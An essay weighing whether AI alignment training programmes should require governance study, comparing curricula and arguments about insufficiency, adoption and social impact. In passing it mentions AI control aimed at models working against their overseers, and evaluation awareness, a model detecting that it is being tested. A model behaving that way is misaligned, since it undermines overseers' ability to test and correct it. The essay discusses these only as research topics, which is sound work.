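# Should engineers training for AI alignment work have to study governance and policy?

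## What the disagreement is about

Designers of programmes that train people for technical AI safety work disagree about whether their students must also study AI governance. These programmes include open online courses, bootcamps, research fellowships, student groups and university classes. They teach machine learning and methods for alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. *Chapter 04* of the online textbook AI Safety Atlas (Martinet, 2024) borrows a broad definition of AI governance as the study and shaping of the norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions that affect how people research, build, deploy and use AI.

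For a course designer, the disagreement is about how to use limited hours. *Technical AI Safety*, a free online course from the London nonprofit BlueDot Impact, takes 30 hours. It has six five-hour units, each with two to three hours of reading and writing and a two-hour discussion. In a course of that length, giving one unit to governance would take a sixth of the time away from technical material. The designer would have to cut something roughly the size of the exercises on looking inside a model and working out how it computes its answers, which take about two and a half hours in the outline of BlueDot's *The technical challenge with AI*. BlueDot kept that material and has no unit on regulation. The closest it comes is an hour on how AI companies test their models for safety. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group run by the MIT student group MAIA, spends its seventh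 week on governance and legal liability.

The technical hours start from the fact that developers train a modern AI model's behaviour rather than writing it line by line. They adjust the model's numerical weights until its outputs score well, and a model can score well for reasons nobody intended. Engineers learn reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. They also learn how this goes wrong when the ratings reward something other than what the developers wanted. They learn to run evaluations, which test what a model can and will do, and red-teaming, in which testers attack the model. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a model's internals what computation it performs. In AI control, engineers design monitoring and restrictions that should hold even if the model is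 working against its overseers. Scalable oversight covers ways for people to supervise work they cannot check directly, for instance by having two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.

### What counts as governance content

Governance content has four parts here: regulation, compute governance, standards and international coordination. An engineer might run into any of them at work.

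Regulation is the part made up of rules that a legislature or agency sets and can penalise people for breaking. For example, if an engineer fine-tunes an existing model (trains it further on new data) and wants to release the result, her company may count as the "provider" of a general-purpose model, which has duties under EU law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company becomes a provider only if the modification used more than one-third of the computation that went into training the original. If the original took $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, the threshold is $10^{24}$, and a fine-tuning run that used a thousandth of the original computation falls far below it.

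Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips and data centres it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why chips are a better means of control than data or algorithms. Inspectors can detect a large cluster, sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, operations can be counted, and very few firms make the hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) attributes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips to a single manufacturer, TSMC. Governments could use compute governance to see who is training what, direct computing power towards some uses, or enforce a prohibition. One mechanism Sastry and colleagues discuss would require developers and cloud providers to report the compute used in training. An engineer would then have to work out how many operations her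 run took, and whether abandoned attempts count. Sastry and colleagues disagree considerably among themselves about which of their mechanisms would be desirable, so teaching this material would mean teaching an unresolved debate as well as facts.

Standards are agreed written specifications for how to build, test or manage a system. They are often voluntary until a law or a contract refers to them. One question for a standard might be what to record about a benchmark run so that another team can trust the score. NIST, the US standards agency, took comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft about this question, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises the draft as three stages: settle the objective and pick the benchmark, run the test, then analyse and report the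 results.

International coordination covers what governments do jointly about AI or agree to check in one another, from treaties to shared testing. An engineer at a government institute who builds a test for AI agents (systems that plan, use tools and carry out tasks) may need to know whether a partner institute abroad could run the same test and get a comparable result. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a joint exercise on that problem, led by the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan, with tests on fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. The best-practice document that the same network of institutes issued a year later (NAAIMES, 2026) would help this engineer little, because it excludes agent evaluations and red-teaming and refers readers to other sources, including the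 NIST draft.

The parts overlap, since the EU question about fine-tuning depends on how much compute is used. The bigger problem for course design is that governance courses mostly teach something other than these workplace questions. MAIA's *Week 7* has three learning objectives: to explain why AI harms fit badly into existing liability law, to describe compute governance with its strengths and limits, and to assess how well US export controls on chips have worked against China. BlueDot Impact tells applicants that its separate 40-hour course, *Frontier AI Governance*, is not about corporate compliance. An engineer could do well in either and still not know whether her fine-tuned model makes her company a provider. When two designers argue about "governance" for engineers, one may mean export controls and the other documentation.

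### The arrangements in dispute

Governance can be part of the required core, the material that every participant must complete. MAIA does this by setting aside a single week for it. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025), a course design for universities, instead proposes teaching law and policy throughout the technical material, from data collection to monitoring after release, and argues against putting them in separate courses. A designer can cut a separate block when time runs short, and a learner can skip it. Material spread through the course is harder to remove, but it requires a technical teacher who knows some law.

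At the other end, people training for alignment research take a technical course, people heading for policy take a governance course, and neither group has to study the other's material. Windows on Theory's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) introduces a university class that focuses on the technical aspects of making AI go well, especially measurement and scale. In 2024, BlueDot Impact made the division explicit in its twelve-week *AI Governance Course*, telling technical people interested in alignment research that the alignment course was probably a much better match. BlueDot has since replaced the governance course with the 40-hour course. It requires no earlier BlueDot course, and its intended participants include engineers curious about governance.

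A middle position is for technical and policy learners to take the same introductory course, on why advanced AI might be dangerous and who can do something about it, before they specialise. BlueDot Impact recommends a similar course, the 25-hour AGI Strategy, before its specialised ones. How much governance every engineer learns then depends on what the shared course covers and whether anyone can skip it.

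The last arrangement would add only technical governance to the technical track. Engineers would learn the technical work that rules depend on, such as evaluations, audits and ways to verify compliance, and leave statutes and diplomacy to others. *Position* (2024), a paper on why effective governance needs technical research and talent, lists questions that policymakers cannot settle alone, including which criteria should classify a system as high-risk, whether developers are meeting their obligations, and how to monitor compute use. *Techies Wanted*, a career guide for people with science and engineering backgrounds, groups evaluations, compute governance mechanisms and information security as technical infrastructure for governance.

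This arrangement can be hard to distinguish from ordinary alignment training, because alignment courses already teach evaluations. A designer could relabel that unit "technical governance" without changing it and claim to have settled the matter. The label is justified only if the engineer learns what decision the test informs, who makes that decision, and what kind of result would change it. The Global Network Initiative's *MAP AI Literature Review* describes AI safety and AI governance as overlapping but distinct domains, and this arrangement sits roughly where they overlap.

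### Mattering, knowing and having to study

People who debate this question often treat three claims as one: that governance matters, that engineers should know about it, and that a course should require them to study it.

Martinet writes that technical safety research is necessary but cannot on its own meet the full range of challenges from advanced AI. Someone who favors separate tracks for engineers and governance specialists can agree, because the claim implies that some people must do governance work well but leaves open who they are. Surgeons, for example, don't have to study procurement just because their hospital depends on its procurement office.

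The second claim needs a premise about engineers in particular. It might be that they make better technical choices when they know the rules, or that policymakers will come to them with the questions in *Position*. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) offers such a premise by treating regulation as an input to design, on the grounds that engineers build guardrails, audit trails and oversight mechanisms. This is persuasive for engineers who ship products but weaker for interpretability researchers, who may never build an audit trail. The second claim also leaves open how much an engineer should know. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* asks for working fluency with risk-management frameworks and the laws that bind deployed systems. A more modest version would require only that engineers recognise a legal question and know whom to ask.

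The third claim depends on more than the first two. Even if engineers should know some governance, compulsion adds little if they would learn it anyway on the job, from a colleague in the policy team, or in an optional course they choose when they need it. Compulsory teaching also has to teach people something they would not otherwise have learned, and that has to be worth more than whatever the designer removed to make room, which in the 30-hour course might be the interpretability exercises. These are empirical questions, and someone who fully accepts the first two claims can still reject the third on any of them.

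BlueDot illustrates the gap. It gives more hours to its governance course than to its technical one, so it evidently thinks governance is important. It tells applicants to the technical course that AGI Strategy is "not required, but strongly recommended", which is close to the second claim, but it still admits engineers who haven't taken AGI Strategy.

A company can also make study compulsory without accepting the first claim. It may put its engineers through a compliance module because a law binds the company, even though its managers think the law does nothing for safety.

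### What "required" means in a course nobody has to take

"Required" means different things in different settings, which complicates the disagreement. A degree requirement has force because the university can withhold the degree. The University of Colorado Boulder's *CSCA 5284*, a course on AI ethics and policy for computing students, ends in a final exam and counts towards a degree. The exam is lenient. Students get two attempts, graders look for completion and responsiveness, and each student then reviews three classmates' work. Students take the course for the credit, and if a department makes such a course compulsory, a student who refuses to take it does not graduate.

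An open online course has much less to withhold from participants who skip material. The Center for AI Safety's course, AI Safety, Ethics and Society, awards a certificate to people who attend the taught phase and submit something from a personal project. *Join the AISES course* lists a full governance chapter in the textbook, covering companies, nations, international bodies and compute, but the project can be on any related topic. Under BlueDot Impact's *Policies*, a participant who misses a week joins another group or catches up with the facilitator. In such courses, "required" means that the organisers give everyone the material and offer a certificate, or a place on the next course, to those who go through it.

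Student groups have even less leverage. MAIA assigns no work outside its meetings, so its governance requirement is one session with five core readings, which participants presumably do during the meeting. Many groups do not design their own core curriculum. BlueDot Impact lets them run its courses locally and supplies sample advertising text, so its decision about what every participant must read can spread to campuses where nobody debated it.

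Bootcamps, which pack coding practice into a few full-time weeks, and research fellowships, in which people work on a project under a mentor, fall somewhere between a degree and a free course in how much they can require of participants. Places are scarce and participants have set aside the time, so an organiser who schedules a governance session can expect most of them to attend, though they may not pay attention if a research deadline is close.

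Learners in a free course can also respond to a new requirement by leaving. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reports that 67% of participants in BlueDot's alignment course attended the eighth session, compared with 71% in the March cohort, and guesses that an extra session added that summer might be the reason. A difference of four percentage points between two cohorts is weak evidence for this. BlueDot now teaches its technical course in six units.

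## What current programmes require

Organisers decide what goes on the syllabus even when they cannot make anyone attend. The programmes compared here range from a 75-minute set of recorded talks to a twelve-week research fellowship, and most include some governance. ARENA, a London bootcamp built around coding exercises, has no governance unit.

### Short courses, reading groups and a textbook

Google DeepMind's short course on AGI safety (the safety of AI as generally capable as people) is for students, researchers and professionals. Its three parts cover the alignment problem, the company's technical approach and its governance approach. The governance part has three talks totalling 18 minutes, about a quarter of the course: seven minutes on institutional approaches to safety, four on the safety practices of frontier developers, and seven on evaluations for dangerous capabilities. None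 of the talks has law, standards or compute in its title. On a strict reading, the evaluations talk is technical, which leaves 11 minutes on governance.

The MIT reading group spends one week on governance, after six weeks on AI trends, misalignment, threats and technical methods and before a final session on research and careers. MAIA changed its interpretability and evaluations week between the spring and summer of 2026. The new description drops alignment auditing and adds evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. The description of the governance week did not change, though the readings may have.

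Other student groups divide the material differently. At the University of Southern California, AI Safety USC combines alignment and governance in one curriculum and warns participants who know one subject well that the other may interest them less. At Brown University, BAIST (2026) runs a separate policy programme, with two-hour meetings on auditing, compute governance, US policy, and the rules in the EU and China. The Brown programme is optional, but it covers far more governance than an MIT student gets in one week.

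The Center for AI Safety has made one course for a general audience and one for people who already know machine learning, and only the general one has a governance unit. The 2024 run of the general course, AI Safety, Ethics and Society, assumed no technical knowledge and had nine taught weeks and four project weeks, at about five hours a week. The first taught week was an ice-breaker, which left eight for content. If the textbook's governance chapter filled one of those, governance took up an eighth of the content, the same share as in the MIT group. The organisers also considered an advanced track that would have skipped the weeks on AI fundamentals and catastrophic risks, so experienced participants would still have studied governance.

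The center's older course, Intro to ML Safety, has seven sections: deep learning background, hazard analysis, robustness, monitoring, alignment, systemic safety and existential risk. Students write code to attack models and detect anomalies. The systemic safety section comes closest to governance, but it is about using AI to improve things like institutional decision-making and hardly covers rules for AI developers. The center has therefore designed two introductions to AI safety, and it left governance out of the one for people it expected to be machine learning researchers.

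The AI Safety Atlas, a textbook from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, covers alignment and, in its fourth chapter, governance. Whether an engineer has to read that chapter depends on whoever assigns the book.

### University courses

It can be hard to say whether a course teaches governance, as Harvard's CS 2881 shows. Boaz Barak, who teaches it and also works at OpenAI, asked for ideas in *Call for suggestions* and included "Talk about policy as well" among his aims. His later announcement on Windows on Theory listed 19 questions the class might take up. Two are about surveillance and warfare, but none is about regulation or standards.

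Barak's AI safety course, *CS 2881R* (2025), scheduled 13 lectures of two and three-quarter hours each, with mandatory attendance. No lecture has governance in its title, but regulatory approaches, standards-setting and audits are listed under a session called "Emotional Reliance and Persuasion". They don't fit that title and are probably left over from an earlier plan. Partway through the course, Barak wrote in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that it was a "tasting menu" whose policy topics included regulation and responsible scaling (company commitments to add safeguards as models become more capable). Regulation therefore probably came up, but for less than a full lecture.

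A looser definition would also include the sessions on content policies, on economic effects and on military uses, bringing the total to four of 13.

Students in Harvard's AI safety course could pass without doing any governance work. According to the head teaching assistant's *Reflections on TA'ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, applicants reproduced a published safety result to get in, and the midterm assignment was to reproduce another. For the final project, students extended a known result or did new research. Some chose governance, one of the project topics listed in Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025). In a feedback form that 21 of 69 students filled in, some reported a clearer idea of how engineering and governance fit together, while a recurring suggestion was more technical lectures. The teaching assistant used ChatGPT to summarise those answers, so they are a rough guide to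 what students wanted.

One of the 19 sessions on Stanford's autumn 2024 schedule for CS120 is a guest lecture by Anka Reuel on technical AI governance. The course required attendance and set weekly quizzes on the lectures and required readings, which may have included questions about Reuel's lecture (Stanford, 2024). Students could also write policy recommendations for their final project. Those who wanted more could take a separate course the following winter, with weeks on copyright and on what makes a good evaluation (Stanford, 2025). The syllabus of another Stanford governance course also lists Reuel and mentions that she was a vice chair for the EU's first code of practice on general-purpose AI.

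*AI Safety and Alignment* (Barez, 2025) describes a five-day Oxford course with four topics, the last of which is the "sociotechnical aspects" of alignment. One guest lecturer, Robert Trager, came from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Sociotechnical questions also include many outside governance, such as how people come to rely on a model, so the whole topic probably shouldn't be counted as governance.

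### A bootcamp and a fellowship

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, or ARENA, takes about 30 people. Its ninth round runs from 5 October to 6 November 2026. After an optional week on neural networks, participants spend a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning, evaluations and a research project. In the evaluations week they build a benchmark and run it with software from the UK's AI Security Institute. Regulators might rely on this kind of test, but the course outline has no session on how they use the results.

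Participants in the January 2026 round of ARENA don't seem to have missed studying governance and policy. According to ARENA's report on that round, five of the 29 thought the programme was too short, mainly because they wanted to learn more about technical AI safety. The organisers also surveyed participants' confidence before and after the programme, but the survey covered subjects that were taught, such as interpretability and reinforcement learning, so it can't show much about a subject that was left out.

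ARENA's lack of governance content should not be given too much weight, because the organisers say it is not a true entry-level programme and advertise mostly where people already know something about AI safety. An engineer may have done the governance week at MIT before arriving, or may come from BlueDot Impact's technical course without having studied any governance. ARENA selects for technical aptitude and likelihood of pursuing AI safety, neither of which requires knowledge of governance.

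The MATS fellowship mostly separates people by research area. Applicants choose among seven tracks, including Empirical, Theory, and Policy & Governance, and then among streams, each with its own mentors and research agenda. In MATS's *Autumn 2026* programme, one stream works on mathematical explanations of neural networks, and another on forecasting and governance. The governance track has room for technical people too, since MATS's *Policy and Governance* page lists evaluations, safeguards and monitoring systems among the track's subjects.

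Fellows in every track can still encounter some governance. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* page mentions seminars on both technical and governance research, and MATS expects fellows to attend most organised events. MATS does not publish the split between the two subjects. Its *Program Overview* lists two or three seminars and workshops a week, which would be 24 to 36 over twelve weeks. If each lasted an hour and half were about governance, they would take 12 to 18 hours out of 480, or less than 4%. Fellows must also write a research plan with a theory of change, which explains how the work would reduce risk. To do this well, someone building an evaluation might have to say which company or government would act on the result.

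MATS used to address this more directly. Reviewers found that its summer 2023 scholars were much better at planning their research than at explaining why it would help. The following winter, MATS invited scholars to weekly strategy discussions of 60 to 90 minutes, with governance in the sixth of seven weeks. Scholars struggled to find time for the later sessions, so for summer 2024 MATS cut the series to five weeks and put governance last. The core reading for that week took 25 minutes and covered a proposed pause on AI development, responsible scaling policies, and an argument that regulation could increase the risk of extinction. Two of the discussion questions were about what technical research would make a pause or a scaling policy work better. Those questions are more clearly written for engineers than any other governance material in these programmes.

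### The programmes side by side

If a programme does not give hours for each unit, the shares below are shares of its sessions or topics. "Compulsory" means the organisers expect everyone to attend or complete the unit.

| Programme | Audience | Total length | Governance units | Compulsory? | Share of taught time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind short course | Students, researchers, professionals | 75 minutes | Three talks, 18 minutes | No, self-study | 18 ÷ 75 = 24% |
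| AI Safety, Ethics and Society, 2024 | General | 13 weeks × 5 hours = 65 hours | One textbook chapter | Attendance needed for certificate | Not stated; 1 ÷ 8 = 12.5% if it filled one content session |
| MAIA, summer 2026 | Newcomers | 8 weeks; hours not stated | One week | Yes, as part of the core | 1 ÷ 8 = 12.5% |
| AI Safety Atlas | Readers of a textbook | Not stated | Chapter 4 | No | Not stated |
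| Barez, Oxford, 2025 | People at Oxford | 4 lectures × 3 hours = 12 hours | Part of one topic in four | Not stated | Not stated; below 1 ÷ 4 = 25% if topics are equal |
| Stanford CS120, 2024 | University students | 19 sessions; hours not stated | One guest lecture | Yes | 1 ÷ 19 = 5% |
| Barak, Harvard, 2025 | Graduate level, with machine learning | 13 × 2.75 = 35.75 hours | None by title; bullet points in one lecture | Yes, if taught | Between 0 and 2.75 ÷ 35.75 = 8% |
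| Intro to ML Safety | People who know machine learning | 7 sections; hours not stated | None | Not applicable | 0 ÷ 7 = 0% |
| ARENA, October 2026 | People who can code in Python | 4 weeks, plus 1 optional | None | Not applicable | 0 ÷ 4 = 0% |
| MATS, winter 2027 | Researchers, all backgrounds | 12 weeks × 40 hours = 480 hours | Some seminars; a separate track | Most events expected | Not stated |

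Governance gets a smaller share of the more technical programmes, falling from about a quarter of DeepMind's talks to an eighth of the MIT reading group, a twentieth of the Stanford course and nothing at ARENA. But hands-on work may not be the cause. Intro to ML Safety is a survey course with lectures and readings, and it has no governance unit either. Like ARENA, it has an audience chosen for technical skill. MATS is more hands-on than any of the courses and still offers governance seminars and a track for people who want to specialise in the subject.

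Shares can also mislead about how much anyone learns. DeepMind's 24% is 18 minutes, while a single full lecture at Harvard would be 165 minutes, about nine times as long, but only 8% of the course.

The programmes differ in how much governance they teach, but most teach it late. It comes in the last part of DeepMind's course, the seventh of eight weeks at MIT, the fifteenth of 19 sessions at Stanford and the final week of the 2024 MATS discussions. Harvard's bullet points on it are in the eleventh of 13 lectures. The Atlas, which covers it in chapter 4, may be an exception. One good reason for this order is that people can judge a proposed rule better once they understand the problem it addresses. But it also puts governance at the point where attendance is most likely to drop, as MATS found with its discussion groups.

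The units also have little content in common. MIT students read about liability and export controls, DeepMind's learners hear about a developer's own practices, and Stanford students had a lecture on technical governance. The total number of weeks across programmes is therefore a poor measure of whether engineers are learning any particular body of governance knowledge.

### How far the comparison reaches

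The table covers programmes well known in AI safety and a few university courses with public schedules. It is not a random sample or a systematic review. Including other courses, such as Princeton's *COS 598A* and *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (Wang, 2025), could change the results for universities. Three rows describe courses from before 2025, which their organisers may have changed since.

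The online catalogue *Self-study* covers more curricula than the table, but less precisely. It lists 24 curricula and reading lists, and tags 15 of them as technical alignment. Only three of those 15 also have the governance tag: the Atlas, the MATS discussion curriculum and a collection of papers from the organisation Arkose. The tags miss small amounts of governance. Stanford's course, for example, has a guest lecture on it but no governance tag. Still, the tags are consistent with the table, which shows governance as at most a minor subject in technical curricula.

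Neither source can show what teachers said in class, what engineers had already learned elsewhere, or why a unit is missing. A designer may have decided that engineers don't need to study governance, assumed that another course would teach it, or had nobody available to teach it. These explanations call for different remedies.

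## The case for requiring governance

Critics of technical courses that omit governance argue that graduates need it to do useful work, because the value of a technical result depends on whether and how people use it. An engineer who makes a model obey its owner can still leave most of the danger in place, because the owner may be reckless or malicious. Her method may go unused because it costs too much, or a company may use it in a way that makes a disaster more likely. If she can't anticipate these outcomes, she may spend years on work that achieves nothing or does harm.

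These arguments have different premises and support teaching different things, though people often treat them as one. To test them all, suppose an engineer at a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) invents a method that makes a new model much less likely to act against its instructions, but using the method delays the model's release by two months.

### Insufficiency: alignment leaves other dangers

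In *Alignment is not all you need*, Adam Jones of BlueDot Impact assumes that AI able to do most remote jobs may arrive within a few years, and describes what could go wrong even if it does what its creators intend. Developers would race, since anyone who slowed down for safety could lose ground to someone less careful. Whoever controlled the systems would control much of the world's production, and could use that to dominate others militarily and politically. People whose labour nobody needed would lose the leverage that makes others treat them well. Jones doubts that a universal basic income would fix this. A state that drew its wealth from AI would have little reason to keep paying people who contributed nothing to it, and he finds it hard to imagine the United States sharing that wealth with Russia and China.

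The premises are roughly these:

1. An aligned system does what its developer or owner intends.
2. Owners can intend harm, act carelessly, or take risks because their competitors do.
3. Some harms, such as mass unemployment, can come from many systems at once without anybody intending them.
4. So disasters remain possible even if every system is aligned.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, reaches the same conclusion in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025). He writes that alignment is enough for safety only if systemic effects cause no catastrophe and the people in control are reliably benevolent and responsible. He compares AI with nuclear technology, where engineers have almost completely solved the equivalent of alignment. Reactors reliably produce energy and bombs reliably destroy cities when their users want them to, but nuclear war remains a danger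 for institutional reasons.

The nuclear comparison is good evidence that technology can work as intended and still threaten everyone. It is a weaker guide to how much alignment matters, because a bomb has no goals and an AI system might. Casper is also glad that reactor disasters are rare, and engineering is part of the reason they are.

Much depends on the first premise. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* defines a solution to technical alignment as AI that follows its instructions faithfully and accurately explains its reasoning. Such a system could still carry out harmful instructions. A commenter on Jones's post described a more ambitious kind of alignment, in which AI shares human values and would use the economy for everyone's benefit even if people no longer controlled it. Jones conceded that AI acting in humanity's best interests would probably deal with both concentrated power and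 economic dependence, though he thought it would make coordination harder. The insufficiency argument is therefore much stronger against the less ambitious kind of alignment, which Jones thinks many people are aiming for.

Another objection is that sufficiently capable AI will solve the political problems too. A commenter on Casper's essay expects systems far more competent than people to make most worries about today's institutions obsolete within a few decades. Jones considers a version of this objection and answers that AI may not be able to help until it can already cause the problems. That seems right for the transition to such systems, when today's engineers will be working.

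The two-month method would still be well worth having if it worked perfectly and removed only a third of the total danger. The insufficiency argument implies that somebody should work on the other two-thirds.

Casper goes further. He thinks it more likely than not that developers are already good enough at alignment, and that getting better at it could speed up AI development and make misuse worse. Some researchers share part of that optimism. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. It also reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a UK research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The article itself, however, describes some of the biggest problems as far from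 solved.

If Casper is right, programmes should train fewer alignment engineers and more people to work on his priorities of building government capacity, transparency and disaster preparedness. It is not obvious why they should instead keep training the same number of alignment engineers and add a week on export controls.

### Adoption: a method that nobody uses

A safety method reduces risk only if somebody uses it, and the people who would have to pay for it may have little reason to. The premises are:

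1. The method costs its user money or time.
2. The user bears the whole cost, while much of the harm it prevents would fall on other people.
3. A company adopts a method when its own benefit, including penalties avoided and customers won, exceeds the cost.
4. So companies will leave some worthwhile methods unused unless a law, a contract or an agreement with competitors changes the calculation.

David Krueger's talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* gives an extreme case in which a developer can make a billion dollars from a system that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With about eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths. The developer's own risk of dying is one in a million, which many people would accept for far less than a billion dollars.

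This also answers a commenter on Jones's post, who argued that a company has every reason to use an alignment solution because its own people would die without one. They would, but the incentive is strong only if they think disaster is likely. If they put the chance at one in a million, the incentive is tiny, and a company confident in its own model may put the chance even lower.

The same calculation applies to the two-month delay. Let $\Delta p$ be the reduction in the chance of a serious accident, $L$ the company's own loss if the accident happens, and $C$ the cost of the delay. The company has a financial reason to use the method only if

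$$\Delta p \times L > C.$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that the method cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point, the accident would cost the company \$20 billion, and the delay costs \$500 million. The expected benefit to the company is \$200 million, so it releases the model without the method. If the accident would cost the world \$1 trillion, the expected benefit to everyone is \$10 billion, twenty times the cost of the delay.

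A regulator could close the gap with an expected penalty of more than \$300 million for skipping the method. The engineer could also close it herself by cutting the delay from two months to three weeks. At the same cost per day, the method would then cost about \$175 million, and the company would have a reason to adopt it. So the engineer can learn from the adoption argument to treat cost as part of the research problem. She may not need a governance course for that, since her manager will probably tell her that two months is too long.

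Even easy technical problems can go unsolved for lack of motivation. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, has said he would not expect the field to fail if it only had to train away easily detectable bad behaviour. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* quotes him and disagrees, arguing that governments and developers do not yet take the risk of extinction seriously enough.

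The adoption argument is weaker, though, for the many alignment methods that also make a better product. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works part-time at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, observes that companies almost instantly use anything that helps an AI system do what people want. Customers pay for a model that follows instructions, but they are much less likely to pay for protection against a rare disaster that would mostly hurt strangers. The argument is therefore strongest for methods that provide such protection.

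### Direction: who uses the result, and how

Quick adoption is part of what worries Critch. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), he argues that no technical advance in AI safety is safe in itself. His argument can be set out like this:

1. The same result can lower or raise risk, depending on who uses it and for what.
2. People can partly foresee these uses if they understand the companies and governments involved.
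3. Researchers influence which results exist and who receives them.
4. So researchers who want to reduce risk have to think about how others will use their work.

Critch gives examples from areas that an alignment course would teach. An obedient model will help a programmer build an unsafe one. Interpretability tools help developers understand their models, which can speed up the development of more powerful ones. A truthful model will give accurate answers to someone with a dangerous project. Critch does not conclude that engineers should avoid these areas, or that faster development is always bad. He suggests that it might be safer to develop powerful AI before a large surplus of computing power builds up for it to exploit.

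Krueger also argues that nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful, but that improving its alignment makes it worth a lot of money before it becomes trustworthy. The developer then has a strong incentive to release it. On this view, an engineer who only partly aligns a system could make deployment more dangerous.

The two-month method could reduce or increase the overall risk of a catastrophe. Suppose, again with invented figures, that all the risk comes from whichever company releases the next generation of models first. A careful company's model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, or 1% with the method, while a less careful rival's model has a 5% chance. The careful company currently has an 80% chance of releasing first, but the two-month delay may reduce that.

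| Situation | Chance the rival is first | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the method | 20% | 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 5% = 2.6% |
| The careful company uses it and has a long lead | 30% | 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% = 2.2% |
| The careful company uses it and has a short lead | 50% | 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 5% = 3.0% |
| A rule makes both use it, which halves the risk of each model | 20% | 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 2.5% = 1.3% |

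The method lowers the overall risk if the rival's chance of being first is below 40%, and raises the risk if that chance is above 40%. The engineer's tests would come out the same in every row where the company uses the method. To know whether she has made the world safer, she would have to know how close the rival is and whether a rule binds both companies.

Several commenters on Critch's post thought he had overstated the case. The best objection was that if an AI system with the wrong goals is a much bigger danger than an obedient system in the wrong hands, then research on obedience helps on average, even if it sometimes does harm. A researcher could then work on it without tracing every possible use. This is reasonable, and Critch's argument does not refute it, but it depends on a judgement about which danger is bigger, which is partly about politics.

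Another commenter proposed an exception for work that improves safety culture, such as demonstrations that someone can strip a model's safeguards, or tests for dangerous capabilities. Someone replied that the benefit depends on publication, since a shady company could keep the same findings to itself and use them to get around the safeguards. This supports Critch, because publishing is a decision about who receives the result.

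The most important objection for a course designer came from a commenter who doubted that good social models exist for any technology, even in retrospect. If historians cannot confidently explain how society absorbed an older technology, an engineer is unlikely to predict the effects of her own method after a few hours of teaching, though she might still learn to ask who will use it.

### Whether engineers already think about this

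Steven Byrnes, who works mainly on technical alignment, denied in a comment on Casper's essay that alignment researchers generally think technical work is sufficient. He said he often raises the non-technical problems in public, and that practically every alignment researcher he could think of talks about governance and competitive races all the time. He asked whom Casper was arguing against.

Casper replied that he was less interested in what people said than in what they did. He wrote that large parts of the AI safety community, including most people working on interpretability, deception and scalable alignment, act as if alignment were sufficient. Byrnes called this circular, since Casper had picked out people by their technical work and then used that work as evidence of their beliefs. As counterexamples, Byrnes noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest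 alignment organisations, had left technical work for governance, and guessed that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours was steering about as many people into governance and outreach as into technical alignment. In his last answer, Casper said he was glad if the essay had a small audience, and that he was mainly addressing frontier companies and their allies, whose focus on alignment he considers out of proportion to its usefulness.

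A third participant in the discussion works on technical safety because of comparative advantage, but agrees with Casper about the wider problem and donates almost entirely to governance. They thought, without much confidence, that most technical safety workers around Berkeley and San Francisco were similar.

Byrnes is more convincing about what researchers believe. Someone can work on interpretability all day and still think governance matters more, just as a nurse can think housing policy matters more for health than nursing does. If Byrnes is right, using a required lecture to teach engineers that alignment isn't enough would repeat what many of them already accept.

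But his evidence comes from established researchers and people who comment on alignment forums. New students may be less clear about why their research would help, as MATS found with its 2023 scholars. People can also talk about races all the time while knowing very little about any particular rule.

### From the field to each engineer

Even if all three arguments succeed, they show only that the AI safety field needs people who understand policy, not that each engineer has to be one of them, since people in a field can divide the work.

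Byrnes makes this point with laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. He wants one group to invent better containment equipment and make it cheap and easy to use, another to campaign for laboratories to adopt it, a third to argue against doing some of the research at all, and a fourth to work on stopping bioterrorists. This arrangement does not require the equipment engineers to study law. Casper's nuclear comparison has the same weakness, since the continuing danger of nuclear war does not show that reactor engineers should have studied deterrence.

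Some technical people recognize that they lack the political knowledge that AI safety requires. A commenter in the discussion thread *Buck's Shortform* worries that a government could use AI to set up a permanent dictatorship and thinks any solution is probably political, but admits to knowing nothing about politics. The commenter proposes bringing in politically savvy people before powerful AI arrives.

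The case for a requirement therefore needs an extra premise about engineers, most plausibly that researchers choose their own problems and nobody with policy knowledge checks the choice. This is often true of doctoral students and independent researchers. It is partly true of MATS fellows, who choose a stream but also have mentors. It is much less true of a junior engineer who joins a company and works on whatever her team lead assigns. But even she has chosen an employer, and one reader of Critch's post complained about advice to take a "safety role" that came without an analysis of what the role would do.

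The choice also has to depend on what a course can teach. Critch wants technical staff to form explicit models of how others will apply their ideas. A session on liability law and export controls, like the one in the MIT reading group, would do little to help with that. It would be more relevant to races between countries, which belong to the insufficiency argument. Teaching about regulation and standards fits the adoption argument best, because these can give a company a reason to use a method it would otherwise skip. A course designer who accepts Critch's argument may be teaching the wrong material if they offer a general survey of AI policy.

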